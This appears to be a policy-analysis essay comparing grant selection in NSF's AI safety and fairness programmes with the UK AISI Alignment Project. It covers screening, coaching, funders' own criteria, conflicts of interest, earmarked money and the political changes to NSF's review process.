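There is no good evidence on whether this happened. The programme's public documents contain no sign that either partner pressed for a project, but they probably would not record such pressure. A proper test would compare the ratings of funded and rejected proposals in this programme with those in similar NSF programmes that had no partner, but NSF keeps individual reviews confidential. NSF has hired the research organisations Westat and RAND to evaluate its direct partnerships with private industry, according to the interview request in its *Email for Treatment Projects*. That evaluation covers companies rather than philanthropies, and its stated purpose is to document the benefits of partnerships and what makes them effective, so it may not look for this kind of influence.

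### How NSF's review has changed since

If NSF met its six-month target, it decided the second round around the middle of 2024. The rules for choosing projects have changed considerably since then, and most of the changes concern NSF's own chain of command rather than its private partners.

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). It requires each agency head to put a senior appointee (a presidential or other non-career appointee) in charge of a new process for reviewing grants. Appointees or their designees must approve calls for proposals before the agency issues them. They must also discuss applications with the review panel or programme office, then review awards in advance for consistency with agency priorities and the national interest. Where applicable, awards must "demonstrably advance the President's policy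 priorities".

The order lets agencies keep using peer review as long as it stays advisory. It was already advisory at NSF, but there it was career scientists and managers who could depart from the reviewers' ranking. The order gives that freedom to political appointees and forbids them to "routinely defer" to anyone else's recommendation. If NSF ran the 2023 call again under the order, an appointee would have to approve both its scope and its awards.

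NSF has taken at least some steps to comply with the order. According to its staff memo of 1 December 2025, awards for conferences and workshops needed the division director's agreement and then final approval from the agency's Chief Science Officer, to ensure that they complied.

NSF publicly confirmed the memo's cut in the minimum number of reviews in *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), a notice that took effect on 8 December. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported that *Science* had obtained the memo. The notice is slightly ambiguous about how many reviews NSF staff can conduct. Its summary allows them to conduct one of the two, but the text added to the rules requires at least two reviewers and says reviews "can be conducted internally by NSF staff", without limiting these to one. The memo supports a limit of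 one. Parts of NSF may be stricter in practice. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reported in its *Washington Update* that one directorate's changes include a requirement for at least two external reviews.

Some less noticed changes in the memo would affect a partner that relied on reading the reviews. NSF told officers to keep most panel summaries to five sentences or fewer, and strongly encouraged them to turn down low-scoring proposals without a panel discussion. It also planned to end panelists' right to request discussion of proposals that an officer had set aside. An observer with the rights that Open Philanthropy had in 2023 would now get shorter summaries, and none for some proposals. Programme officers would have more discretion, and there would be less written evidence of how they used it.

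Grants have also become less secure after NSF awards them. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes messages from 2025 in which a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, recommended NSF grants for termination. In one he wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of grants related to misinformation that should end. The White House's science adviser had told Congress that it was not involved in choosing which proposals NSF funds, and the White House denied that the messages contradicted this. These grants were on subjects other than AI safety, but awards from the safety programme could run for up to four years, so many were probably still active at the time. Cancelling a grant changes what gets funded, and neither Open Philanthropy nor the reviewers had any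 part in such decisions.

In 2026 the White House budget office proposed to write the order's approach into the government-wide grant rules. Hundreds of thousands of scientists objected, according to *Scientists overwhelmingly against rule change* (Kovac, 2026). NSF meanwhile drafted new guidance to match the proposal, which was not yet final. *Comments of the Natural Science Collections Alliance on the Draft NSF Guidance* (NSC Alliance, 2026), from an association of natural history museums and herbaria, criticises the draft for making further processing of a proposal depend on approval by an unnamed "NSF leadership official", a step missing from the previous guide. The draft also no longer placed programme approval with the division, but referred to a "supervisory senior scientist" and "senior program staff". In December 2025 NSF had announced a reorganisation with fewer layers of management,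 according to UMBC, a university in Maryland, so this may partly reflect the new structure.

By 17 November 2026 NSF had dropped its plan to match the budget office's proposal, at least for now (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). It is unclear how this affects the step involving the leadership official, because NSF had not expressly tied that step to the proposal. NSF still cannot set aside the executive order.

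NSF now lists Safe Learning-Enabled Systems as archived, but it still accepts philanthropic money for work involving AI. Granted AI describes a later call, co-funded by the Walton Family Foundation, that concerns data for school mathematics rather than safety. The call bars the foundation's staff from applying, much as the 2023 call barred Open Philanthropy's staff. None of the nine programmes that NSF currently presents to potential partners is devoted to AI safety.

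## The Alignment Project: staff screening, coaching and a panel

AISI screened applicants to the Alignment Project before its expert panel reviewed them. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, and AISI invited only some of them to write a full application. AISI had experts called Research Sponsors read the expressions of interest, and it also assigns these experts to help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. AISI does not name them, but most were probably its own staff, because it calls them "AISI Research Sponsors" and later wrote that applicants had worked with "our team".

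### Where applicants dropped out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60.

| Stage | Applications | Successful | Pass rate | Share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | 800+ | 101 | 13% | 94% |
| Full application | 101 | 60 | 59% | 6% |
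| Whole round | 800+ | 60 | 7.5% | 100% |

These percentages treat the total as exactly 800, so the true pass rates for the first stage and the whole round are slightly lower.

About one in eight applicants got past the first stage, and more than half of those were funded. Some of the roughly 700 first-stage rejections came from checks on eligibility and finances rather than from the Research Sponsors' judgement, and AISI has not said how many. But even if 300 applicants had failed those checks, the sponsors would still have turned down four-fifths of the rest.

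Mistakes at the first stage were also harder to correct. The panel could still reject a weak proposal that a sponsor had let through, but it never saw a strong one that a sponsor had rejected. If one in twenty of the sponsors' rejections had been a mistake, the programme would have missed about 35 good projects, more than half as many as it funded.

The 60 grants went to projects from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. AISI did not publish the shortlist by country, so it is unclear at which stage applicants from the other countries dropped out.

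### Judging a project on 1,200 words

The expression of interest consisted mainly of a problem statement and a list of deliverables, each up to 500 words, and a budget narrative of up to 200 words. Applicants also named their collaborators, listed the team's five most relevant research outputs and linked to a profile such as Google Scholar or LinkedIn. The sponsors therefore knew who was applying, and had much less to read about each project than NSF's reviewers, who received descriptions of up to 15 pages.

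The sponsors also had little time. In its guidance, UK AISI set the deadline at 10 September 2025 and promised the first results on 17 September. If 20 sponsors had shared the work, with one reader per application, each would have had to judge 40 applications in a week. Neither the number of sponsors nor the number who read each application is public. AISI set these dates before it knew how many people would apply, so it may have released the first results late. Sponsors could also have started reading applications before the deadline.

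AISI published five criteria:

- Relevance: the project addresses a well-defined problem that fits the programme's aims, preferably one on AISI's research agenda.
- Feasibility: the objectives and methods are clear, and the plan is realistic for the time and money requested.
- Innovation: the work is original and goes beyond small improvements to what exists.
- Actionability: the project has tangible outputs and a plausible way for its findings to reach people who can use them.
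- Capacity: the team has the expertise and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

Innovation, feasibility and capacity resemble things NSF's reviewers consider under both of their general criteria. Actionability is closest to NSF's broader impacts criterion but narrower, because AISI asked applicants to consider the needs of industry or regulators.

UK AISI told applicants that an application had to pass all five criteria to succeed. Such a rule can reject most applications even when each criterion is lenient. If two-thirds of applicants passed each criterion, and passing one were unrelated to passing another, only 13% would pass all five, which matches the actual first-stage pass rate. In practice the criteria overlap, because a strong team usually also writes a feasible plan, so the sponsors must have passed fewer than two-thirds of applicants on at least some criteria.

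The rule works against proposals that are strong on one criterion and weak on another. The mathematician with a theorem about debate would probably do well on innovation but could struggle with actionability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published two versions of the actionability criterion. In the guidance document, it asked for tangible outputs "in line with the Research Priorities", which a theorem about debate would satisfy. On its website, it asked for outputs that could contribute to real-world applications, policy recommendations or the development of safe AI systems. A sponsor who took the website's wording literally might ask who would use the theorem.

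AISI may have applied the rule more loosely than it sounds. When someone at its webinar in August 2025 asked which criteria mattered most, it replied that it judged expressions of interest "holistically". The two answers could both be true if each proposal had to meet a minimum on every criterion and the sponsors then formed an overall view of those that did.

AISI also said at the webinar that it would shortlist proposals by how likely they were to win funding, without a quota. Part of the sponsors' task was therefore to predict what the panel would support. A sponsor who thought an unusual project was excellent but expected the panel to dislike it had a reason to reject it.

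### An earlier programme with outside reviewers

AISI ran its first grant programme, on systemic AI safety, quite differently. The programme offered grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and institutions that use AI. Two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, led the evaluation. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 150 external reviewers drew up a shortlist. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, the chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist, and AISI made the final selection.

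| | Systemic safety grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 300+ | 800+ |
| Who drew up the shortlist | External reviewers | Research Sponsors |
| Shortlisted | 82 (27%) | 101 (13%) |
| Funded, as a share of the shortlist | 20 (24%) | 60 (59%) |
| Funded, as a share of all applications | 7% | 7.5% |

The overall success rates are almost the same, but in the earlier programme the two stages were about equally selective. Outside experts made the first cut, and AISI then used its own judgement to choose among the proposals they had approved. In the Alignment Project, AISI's sponsors used their own judgement first, before any panel had seen the proposals.

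UKRI was one of the Alignment Project's first backers, so AISI could presumably have asked it to organise the reviews again. AISI has not explained why it changed the procedure. It may have wanted to move faster, or doubted that general reviewers could judge alignment research. The field is small, and many of the suitable experts already worked for AISI or might apply for funding.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have reused its Challenge Fund procedure for the coalition, so the private funders were probably not the reason for it. AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, almost five months before the Alignment Project. Applicants to that fund also submitted an expression of interest and then worked with a Research Sponsor on a full application.

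### Coaching the shortlist

AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a sponsor based on the proposal's subject. The two worked together for three or four weeks (AISI gives both figures) before the full application was due on 15 October. The sponsor could advise on the research question, methods, risks and budget, and do a final check of the application against the programme's standards. AISI later wrote that this work had also sharpened applicants' "theory of change", their account of how the research would lead to safer AI.

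Coaching helps newcomers most. AISI wanted economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists who had never worked on alignment. They often have a useful technique but don't know which version of the problem matters. If a mathematician proposes to prove a theorem with an assumption that no real language model would satisfy, the sponsor might suggest weakening that assumption. A panel that saw only the original proposal would probably reject it or fund a less useful project.

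Coaching made applicants' submissions less informative to the panel, because a clear theory of change might reflect the sponsor's understanding rather than the applicant's. It also gave AISI some influence over the content of projects, since applicants hoping for up to £1 million are unlikely to ignore advice from the funder's expert. AISI could use this influence to improve the research or to make it more like AISI's own work.

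Coaching may partly explain why 59% of full applications succeeded. Another reason is that the sponsors had already removed most of the weaker proposals. The fund had also grown considerably since the launch, so it could afford more projects than AISI had planned.

Sponsors stayed involved after the award, typically reviewing progress in monthly calls. The same person could therefore screen an idea, help develop the proposal and oversee the grant. AISI doesn't say whether applicants got the sponsor who had read their expression of interest, but this must often have happened if AISI chose both the reader and the sponsor by expertise.

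AISI did not let an applicant's sponsor join the final panel, which it said was to avoid "advocacy bias". A sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal is likely to want it to win. Sponsors also couldn't tell applicants the result.

AISI gives two versions of the rule on the panel's independence. In its guidance, it says the panel is independent of "assigned" Research Sponsors, which could allow a sponsor to judge proposals that a colleague had coached. In its answers to applicants, it says the panel is independent of the Research Sponsors, which would exclude them all. Under either version, other AISI staff could sit on the panel.

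### Who made the final decision

UK AISI used several names for the bodies that assessed proposals and decided which to fund. In the answers it published on launch day, it said a "formal assessment panel" would make recommendations and the "Selection Board Panel" would then decide. Two weeks later it wrote that "the review committee" would make the final decision. When it announced the grants in February 2026, it said "expert reviewers and a moderation board" had assessed the full proposals.

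The simplest interpretation is that there were two bodies throughout. The expert reviewers would be the assessment panel, and the moderation board would be the Selection Board Panel under another name. However, AISI never says that the two boards are the same. In British usage, moderation often means making different assessors' scores consistent, so the moderation board could have done that and passed the scores to a separate board that decided. AISI wrote that the moderation board assessed proposals, but did not say that it chose among them.

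AISI has not named the members of any of these bodies, or said how many there were or who employed them, so nobody outside the programme can settle this from the membership. If AISI's staff filled the deciding board, the last step would have been much like NSF's, with officials deciding after hearing from experts. If the board included people from the backers, private funders had votes on individual projects, which NSF did not allow its partners.

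### The funders' own criteria

Unlike NSF, AISI let its backers do more than observe. It wrote in its guidance that "Each funder [...] may review and score applications according to their own criteria." In its answers to applicants, it wrote more narrowly that "certain funders" might apply additional scoring. That answer dates from the launch, so AISI did not add it for OpenAI or the other backers that joined later.

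The clause allows funders to score applications, but AISI did not specify how much their scores would count or require them to publish their criteria. Applicants therefore knew that a funder might judge them by criteria they could not see. An AI company in the coalition might give a low score to a project the panel likes, perhaps because the method would not work on the company's own models. The company could block the project if all the scores fed into one common decision, but if each funder only chose what its own money would pay for, another funder could still support the project after the company declined.

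Several details favour the second interpretation. AISI wrote that the funding agreement would be between the host institution and "the funder(s)", that some backers would accept companies, and that backers might set their own terms. This looks more like a shared application process for several funders than a single fund. How the backers decided is still an inference, because they could have chosen projects together and then written separate contracts.

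The guidance places the clause in the second stage, after AISI's sponsors had rejected about seven in eight applicants. Funders' scores could therefore at most have affected which of the 101 shortlisted projects won. If AISI enforced its rule that projects must pass all five common criteria, those scores should not have rescued a project that failed one. Backers could still have influenced the first stage indirectly, because a sponsor who knew what a backer liked could take this into account when predicting whether a proposal would win funding.

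The backers also had a limited power to exclude applicants. Applicants had to give AISI and the backers any information they needed for due diligence on matters such as fraud risk and financial stability. "AISI and partners" reserved the right to remove an application if the answers were unsatisfactory. This power does not extend to scientific merit, and there is no public record of a backer using it.

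No funder has said publicly that it scored applications by its own criteria. The best evidence that a funder had its own criteria concerns CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that runs the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute. According to *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025), CIFAR's contribution of up to $1 million was specifically for Canadian research. CIFAR therefore had at least one criterion of its own, the applicant's country.

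*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects received funding under CIFAR's own programme. Each gets $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. AISI said it would tailor support to each project, so the identical grants suggest that CIFAR set the amount itself. Three of the four project leaders also hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are research posts that CIFAR funds. CIFAR might have favoured researchers it already knew, but it gives these posts to prominent AI researchers, who would probably do well under any funder's criteria. Brooks does not say whether CIFAR scored the proposals separately or took the best Canadian ones from AISI's list.

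The venture capital investors who could back companies almost certainly needed their own criteria, because investors have to consider whether a company will grow and none of the five criteria covers that. This may have been the main reason for the clause. AISI has not said whether the first round led to any such investments.

### Experts, feedback and publication

NSF sent proposals to experts outside the agency, while AISI gave the most selective stage to its Research Sponsors. Sponsors who work on alignment can spot a confused proposal quickly and know what others have already tried. However, they share an employer, and probably many views about which approaches are promising. NSF's outside reviewers were likely to disagree more, which gives an unfashionable idea a better chance of finding a supporter. AISI has not said whether its "expert reviewers" at the second stage included outsiders.

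NSF also sent applicants their reviews and explained its decision, while AISI told applicants in advance that it wouldn't give individual feedback to those it rejected. The roughly 700 people rejected at the first stage therefore couldn't know which criterion they had failed. The 41 rejected at the second stage had received a sponsor's advice, but no explanation of why the panel disagreed. The policy saved AISI's sponsors the days it would have taken to write a few sentences to each of the 700, but it also meant applicants couldn't point out errors in the sponsors' reviews.

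AISI has published its criteria, the number of applications at each stage and a list of the projects it funded, but not scores, funders' criteria or the names of reviewers. NSF doesn't name its reviewers either, but it named the programme officers who ran its call. AISI had named the panel's chair for the systemic safety grants, but for the Alignment Project it gave applicants a shared email address.

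### Advisers and conflicts of interest

AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the sponsors' first review onwards. It did not say what counted as a conflict, who had to declare one, or what would happen once someone did. A sponsor with a friend among the applicants might have passed the application to a colleague, or only mentioned the friendship.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, won one of the 60 grants, and Bengio is one of the programme's expert advisers. When AISI announced the awards, it presented LawZero's project first among three examples and identified Bengio as the founder, but did not mention in that article that he also advised the programme.

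The UK AI Security Institute describes the advisers' role as guiding the programme's research, and no source says that they chose projects. Bengio might have influenced the research agenda, but it was broad enough to include many projects unlike LawZero's. His reputation is more likely to have given LawZero an advantage. The sponsors saw applicants' names, and he is among the best-known researchers in the field and publicly associated with the programme, so a sponsor would need some confidence to reject his organisation after reading 1,200 words.

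AISI could have barred advisers' organisations from applying, much as NSF barred its partners' employees. In such a small field, that would have been a significant loss, because it would have excluded the advisers' colleagues as well as the advisers. Funders usually have advisers stay out of any decision that affects them instead, and announce this. Bengio may well have stayed out, but AISI has not said so.

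Another adviser, Zico Kolter, was an OpenAI board member when the programme launched in July 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Once OpenAI joined the coalition, the programme had an adviser who helped oversee one of its largest private funders.

Kolter's position could matter if he steered the research focus towards questions that suit OpenAI, or if his advice affected which projects OpenAI wanted to support. There is no evidence that he did either, and the first is less likely for this round because the agenda came out before OpenAI joined. The own-criteria clause raises a broader problem because it lets AI companies score research on how to control systems like the ones they sell. A company might know best which methods would work in practice, but it might also prefer methods that don't slow down its products. AISI published no conflict rule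 for funders.

### The second round

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first grants in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer, and it still expected this in March. By 13 August, AISI had updated the programme's website and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run "further academic grant programs".

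AISI gave no reason. It may have run out of money. In February it described £27 million as the total available for alignment research, and by August it said it had awarded over £27 million in the first round. If both figures are right, a second round would have needed new contributions from AISI or its backers. Staff may also have been short of time, since the Research Sponsors now had about 60 projects to follow and would have had to screen and coach a second group of applicants as well.

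The August notice referred researchers to AISI's grants page for news. At the end of May, that page described only the systemic safety programme, which had closed, and the Challenge Fund. The Challenge Fund offers at most £200,000 per project and concentrates on other problems, such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI, so it could not replace a second round for most alignment researchers. AISI had told rejected applicants that they could revise their proposals and reapply in a future round.

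## What a partner's money changes when the partner does not choose

The Alignment Project's fund grew from about £15 million to £27 million between its launch and its first awards. Extra money changes which projects get funded, because it pays for some that would otherwise have missed out. Which ones benefit depends on how the partner's money enters the call.

With pooled money, the agency funds projects in ranked order until the money runs out, but with earmarked money it may have to skip higher-ranked projects to find ones that qualify. In list-picking, the partner chooses which proposals to fund after reviewers have assessed them.

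### Ten proposals and money for six

Suppose reviewers rank ten proposals, all good enough to fund and each costing £500,000. The agency has £2 million, enough for four. A partner adds £1 million, which is enough for two more.

| Partner's money | Winning proposals, by rank | Top-six proposals that miss out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| Pooled | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | None |
| Earmarked for economics | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 6 |
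| List-picking | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 10 | 5, 6 |

In the earmarked case, only the third, eighth and ninth proposals are about economics. The agency charges the third to the partner, which frees £500,000 of the agency's own money for the fifth. The partner's other £500,000 goes to the eighth instead of the sixth, which the reviewers ranked higher. If two of the top six had been about economics, the agency could have charged both to the partner and the earmark would have made no difference. The partner can prevent this substitution by insisting that its money pay only for projects the agency would not have funded anyway. The eighth and ninth would then be funded instead of the fifth and sixth.

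In the last case, the partner likes the seventh and tenth proposals. It can't affect the first four, but it replaces the reviewers' judgement with its own for the remaining two places.

The partner never rates a proposal or changes the ranking in any of these cases, so it could always say truthfully that it had not influenced the review. It could also say that it had no say in who won, but only if the money was pooled and it decided how much to give before seeing the ranking. A partner that saw the ranking first would know that its £1 million would fund the fifth and sixth proposals, and could keep its money if it disliked them.

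### OpenAI's £5.6 million

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was giving the Alignment Project $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the grant does not "create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process". OpenAI said the money would let the programme fund more already vetted projects in the current round.

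The dates support this. Full applications were due in October 2025, and by the time of the announcement OpenAI could describe a large set of proposals that had "undergone expert review". It was too late to change the research agenda or the shortlist. OpenAI could still have picked projects from the shortlist, since AISI's rules let funders apply their own criteria, and a narrow reading of its statement would allow this. But most people would call that an influence on the process, so the money was most likely pooled. The only evidence is OpenAI's own account, and the grant agreement does not appear to be public.

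OpenAI also had a reason not to choose the projects itself. It said it wanted independent teams to explore ideas that might not fit any one organisation's plans, including research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. Its own staff would probably have picked projects closer to their own ideas.

The £5.6 million grant added roughly 12 projects, if each received the average of £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60 projects). By the same estimate, all the money that arrived after the launch (£12 million, from OpenAI and the other new backers) paid for about 27 of the 60.

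The estimate could easily be off by several projects. The £27 million may include non-cash support, and if £5 million of it was cloud-computing credits, the average cash grant falls to about £367,000 and OpenAI's money covers 15 projects. The projects just above the funding line may also have been larger or smaller than average. If each had received the usual maximum of £1 million, OpenAI's money would have covered only five in full. Without that money, AISI might have found another donor or trimmed every grant slightly instead of dropping a dozen projects.

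If AISI followed a ranking, the money that arrived late paid for the lowest-ranked projects that were funded, which the assessors were presumably least enthusiastic or most divided about. This would be true whichever company or philanthropy had supplied the money.

OpenAI said that Renaissance Philanthropy, a US non-profit that runs research funds for donors, was "supporting the grant's administration". AISI also lists Renaissance among the new members of the coalition, without saying whether it gave its own money. Administration could mean anything from handling the transfer to signing agreements with researchers and paying them. If Renaissance signed the agreements, someone had to decide, after AISI had chosen the projects, which ones OpenAI's money would fund. Nothing indicates that Renaissance helped AISI choose.

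### Terms that depended on the funder

The terms of an Alignment Project grant depended partly on which funder provided the money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a standard agreement that was not open to negotiation, but it warned applicants that other funders might issue different terms.

One difference was project length. AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for the projects it paid for directly. This was not a strict limit, but another funder would have suited a team planning an 18-month project better. AISI did not explain why it preferred short projects. It may have wanted to spend the money within the British government's financial year, which ends in March. Projects that began in November, as planned, could have finished by then.

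Companies also depended on the funders willing to back them. If those funders had already spent their money, a start-up ranked 30th could have missed out while a university ranked 50th was funded. Neither of these preferences concerns a research topic, but both work like an earmark.

CIFAR's contribution is a plainer example because it was reserved for Canadian research. The four projects it supported might have won funding without it, in which case CIFAR's money freed other funds for projects elsewhere, as in the economics example. If they would otherwise have missed the funding cutoff, the earmark is the reason they were funded.

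Other conditions mostly affected which teams could manage a grant. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after the team had reported on its milestones. A university can pay salaries while it waits, but a small non-profit may struggle. AISI would consider one advance payment, but only in exceptional circumstances. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the agreement ended. AISI let applicants combine its grant with money from elsewhere as long as they declared it, whereas NSF banned voluntary cost sharing in its 2023 call.

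At a webinar in August 2025, two questioners asked whether funders would have to approve publications, one of them because there seemed to be "multiple funders in the background". UK AISI replied that any restrictions would be decided case by case, depending on the source of the money and the type of project. It advised applicants to clarify the requirements with the funder before releasing results.

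A partner that does not choose projects could still influence when their results are published. Suppose a company funds a project on the condition that it approves any paper before publication. If the team finds that a popular method for monitoring language models fails on that company's products, the company could delay the paper even though it never saw the proposal. There is no evidence that any backer has imposed such a condition, but AISI did not rule it out.

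### Credits, equity and licences

Some of the support was not cash. Transformer reported that Anthropic would provide computing resources in addition to AWS's cloud credits. By August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was also advertising API credits, which are prepaid access to AI models over the internet.

Credits work like earmarked money even if the donor attaches no conditions, because researchers can spend them only on the donor's services. Suppose two proposals are tied at the funding cutoff and each costs £400,000. One needs all of it for salaries, while the other needs half for salaries and half for computing. Credits can cover the computing, so AISI can fund the second proposal with £200,000 in cash. AISI said it would consider applicants' computing needs when deciding what to fund, but it didn't say how. It has funded plenty of theory, so any tilt towards experiments that need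 computing was evidently not overwhelming.

When asked at the webinar how the venture capital for companies would work, AISI said it would follow the standard model and that details such as the timing of offers would come later. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic backer, wrote that the project would "also seek venture capital", which suggests that investors had not yet committed all of this money. A forum post aimed at founders, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, mentioned amounts from $100,000 up to $1–2 million. The post also named Google DeepMind as a collaborator, but AISI does not list the company as a backer, so the post's figures may also be unreliable.

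Venture capital is almost always list-picking, since an investor would hardly agree to buy shares in whichever start-ups a government panel ranked highest.

AISI also set terms for the results. Grant recipients own any intellectual property they develop, but the Alignment Project receives a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use it. The licence is non-exclusive, so recipients can still sell or license their work to others. It is also sub-licensable, so the Alignment Project can allow others to use the work.

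UK AISI wrote that "the Alignment Project" would receive the licence, but the project is a coalition and not obviously a legal person, so it is unclear who would hold the licence. If AISI holds it, the institute could let OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer use a new safety method for free. That could be good for safety, since a method does little good if developers don't adopt it. But a start-up hoping to sell such a method might not apply, because its potential customers could get it from AISI.

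### NSF's programme with Amazon

NSF had tried to separate a company's money from the choice of projects several years earlier. In 2019 it opened a programme with Amazon on fairness in AI, including problems such as software that works worse for some groups than others. ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness* reports that each side committed up to $10 million over three years. The first call offered $7.6 million in total for six to nine projects.

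The National Science Foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2019) says that Amazon "will not play a role in the selection of proposals for award". Under the detailed rules, Amazon could not take part in the review or observe it, and NSF would not show it the proposals. Amazon would get only totals for evaluating the programme, such as the number of proposals received and the number given each rating. Open Philanthropy had much better access as an observer in 2023. NSF did not explain the difference, but a technology company could profit from reading unpublished ideas in its own field.

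Amazon had a larger role once NSF had chosen the winners. Applicants had submitted one budget for the whole project without knowing how much each funder would pay. NSF gave Amazon the winners' names, contact details and budgets. The two funders then told the winners how they would split the cost, and the winners revised their budgets. NSF paid its share through an ordinary grant, and Amazon paid its share directly through its own contract or gift.

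This arrangement resembles pooled money in how NSF chose projects, but not in how researchers received the funds. Each winner also had to reach an agreement with Amazon, which, VentureBeat noted, could review the budget and negotiate terms before signing. NSF wrote that the two funders "intend to jointly support each project", but did not say what would happen if Amazon and a winner failed to agree. Although Amazon could not pick projects, it might have been able to withhold its part of the money from one.

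NSF limited what Amazon could do with this position. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the grant holder asked or consented, and could not try to direct the work. Nobody had to use Amazon's products, and grant holders had to publish all their results promptly, though they could delay publication to file patents. However, Amazon could require its own reports, phone calls and on-site reviews. Project leaders also had to budget for two meetings a year, one in Washington and one in Seattle, where Amazon is based.

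Amazon had a formal say in how researchers licensed their software. Researchers had to release their code under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone, including a company, build it into a closed product. NSF and Amazon ruled out licences such as the GPL, which generally require people who distribute modified versions to share their changes. Any exception needed both funders' agreement. Both funders also received a free, sub-licensable licence to any inventions, much like the one in the Alignment Project.

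These terms could affect which projects NSF funded by discouraging some researchers from applying. Amazon meant to co-fund every project, so a critic of the company could not expect to take NSF's money and refuse Amazon's. The selection clause could not prevent researchers from deciding not to apply for this reason, and a list of winners does not show how many did so.

### Benkler's objection

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticised this kind of industry funding in a 2019 *Nature* commentary, while applicants were preparing proposals for the Amazon programme. He granted that companies' input on the future of AI was essential, but objected that they had gained the power "to frame research on how their systems impact society" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019). His examples included Facebook's investment in an AI ethics centre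 at the Technical University of Munich, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019).

NSF replied by email that Amazon would not select proposals. That doesn't answer the point about framing, because a company that helps define the subject influences the research before anyone applies. NSF's better reply was that partnerships bring "pressing, real-world" problems to university researchers, so it saw industry's help in framing the questions as a benefit. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* later similarly argued that framing questions around real-world data and systems would help companies apply the results quickly.

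The text of the call gives some support to Benkler. Its stated goal was AI systems that people would "readily" accept, and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked a section on embedding its innovations in real systems. A team that wanted to show that police should not use face recognition at all would have struggled to write that section. But the call also welcomed work on the theoretical limits of fairness, including proofs that some definitions of it contradict each other. NSF's computing directorate, which helped run the programme, might well have preferred technical projects even without Amazon's involvement, so the call alone can't show which partner was responsible for the technical emphasis.

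Benkler also claimed that industry money could not fill the gap in public funding "without corrupting the process". Amazon had a stake in the results. Researchers at MIT had found that its Rekognition software could not reliably determine the sex of people with darker skin in some situations, a finding Amazon disputed. VentureBeat compared the programme to tobacco companies sponsoring medical research and soft-drink companies sponsoring obesity studies.

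NSF's safeguards protect fairly well against the crudest form of corruption, a sponsor paying for the answer it wants. Amazon could not choose friendly researchers, and open publication made it harder to suppress a result. The safeguards are weaker against self-censorship. A professor who reports to Amazon, hosts its site visits and hopes for internships for her students may choose a research question less awkward for Amazon without anyone asking her to. In its email, NSF stressed that Amazon's advisers needed the grant holder's consent, but did not mention the reports and site visits that Amazon could demand.

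Neither side had evidence from the programme itself, since NSF did not announce the first ten recipients until March 2020, according to the CCC Blog. A useful test would be whether researchers on these projects were less likely than fairness researchers funded by NSF alone to examine Amazon's products or publish findings that hurt the company.

Benkler concluded from these premises that organisations working to make AI fair must be "publicly funded, subject to peer review and transparent to civil society". The Amazon programme was peer reviewed but only partly publicly funded, and its record on transparency was mixed. Researchers had to publish their results and code, but the award budgets on the National Science Foundation's website covered only the foundation's share, according to its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so readers could not tell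 from those figures how much Amazon had paid each team.

Nicholas Weber, an assistant professor at the University of Washington, told VentureBeat that Amazon was piggybacking on NSF's respected peer review and should "just give money to the National Science Foundation". Researchers would then have had a single grant from NSF, with no separate agreement to negotiate and no reports to write for Amazon. Amazon could not have set its own terms, however, and might have been less interested in giving. Open Philanthropy's later grant to NSF came close to Weber's proposal, although it was for a named programme and gave Open Philanthropy access to proposals.

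Benkler also thought that governments could demand data from technology companies, which he considered more valuable than their money. He argued that public mistrust of the companies gave governments leverage to make them share data with independent researchers through protected databases. In the Amazon programme, Amazon could offer software and computing if it wished, but NSF did not require it to share data about how its systems treated people. This seems to me the strongest part of the objection, because the research a company would least like to see is often impossible without its data, even if an agency awards the grants fairly.

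The same problem arises in the Alignment Project, where the equivalent of data is access to the most capable AI models. Several of the backers sell such models. OpenAI said that companies like it are in a "unique position" to do research that depends on access to frontier models, and that independent researchers often find this work difficult. Its grant paid for more outside research but did not promise deeper access to its models. API credits help, but ordinary API access does not normally let researchers inspect a model's internal workings or retrain it freely. A company can leave the choice of projects entirely to AISI and still limit which projects outsiders can propose by withholding access to its models.

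## What the two programmes funded

NSF's grants mostly went to engineers working to keep robots, vehicles and power grids within safe limits. The Alignment Project supported a more mixed group that included economists and physicists, and its projects were more often about language models or AI in the abstract. The evidence is much better for NSF's first round than for the Alignment Project.

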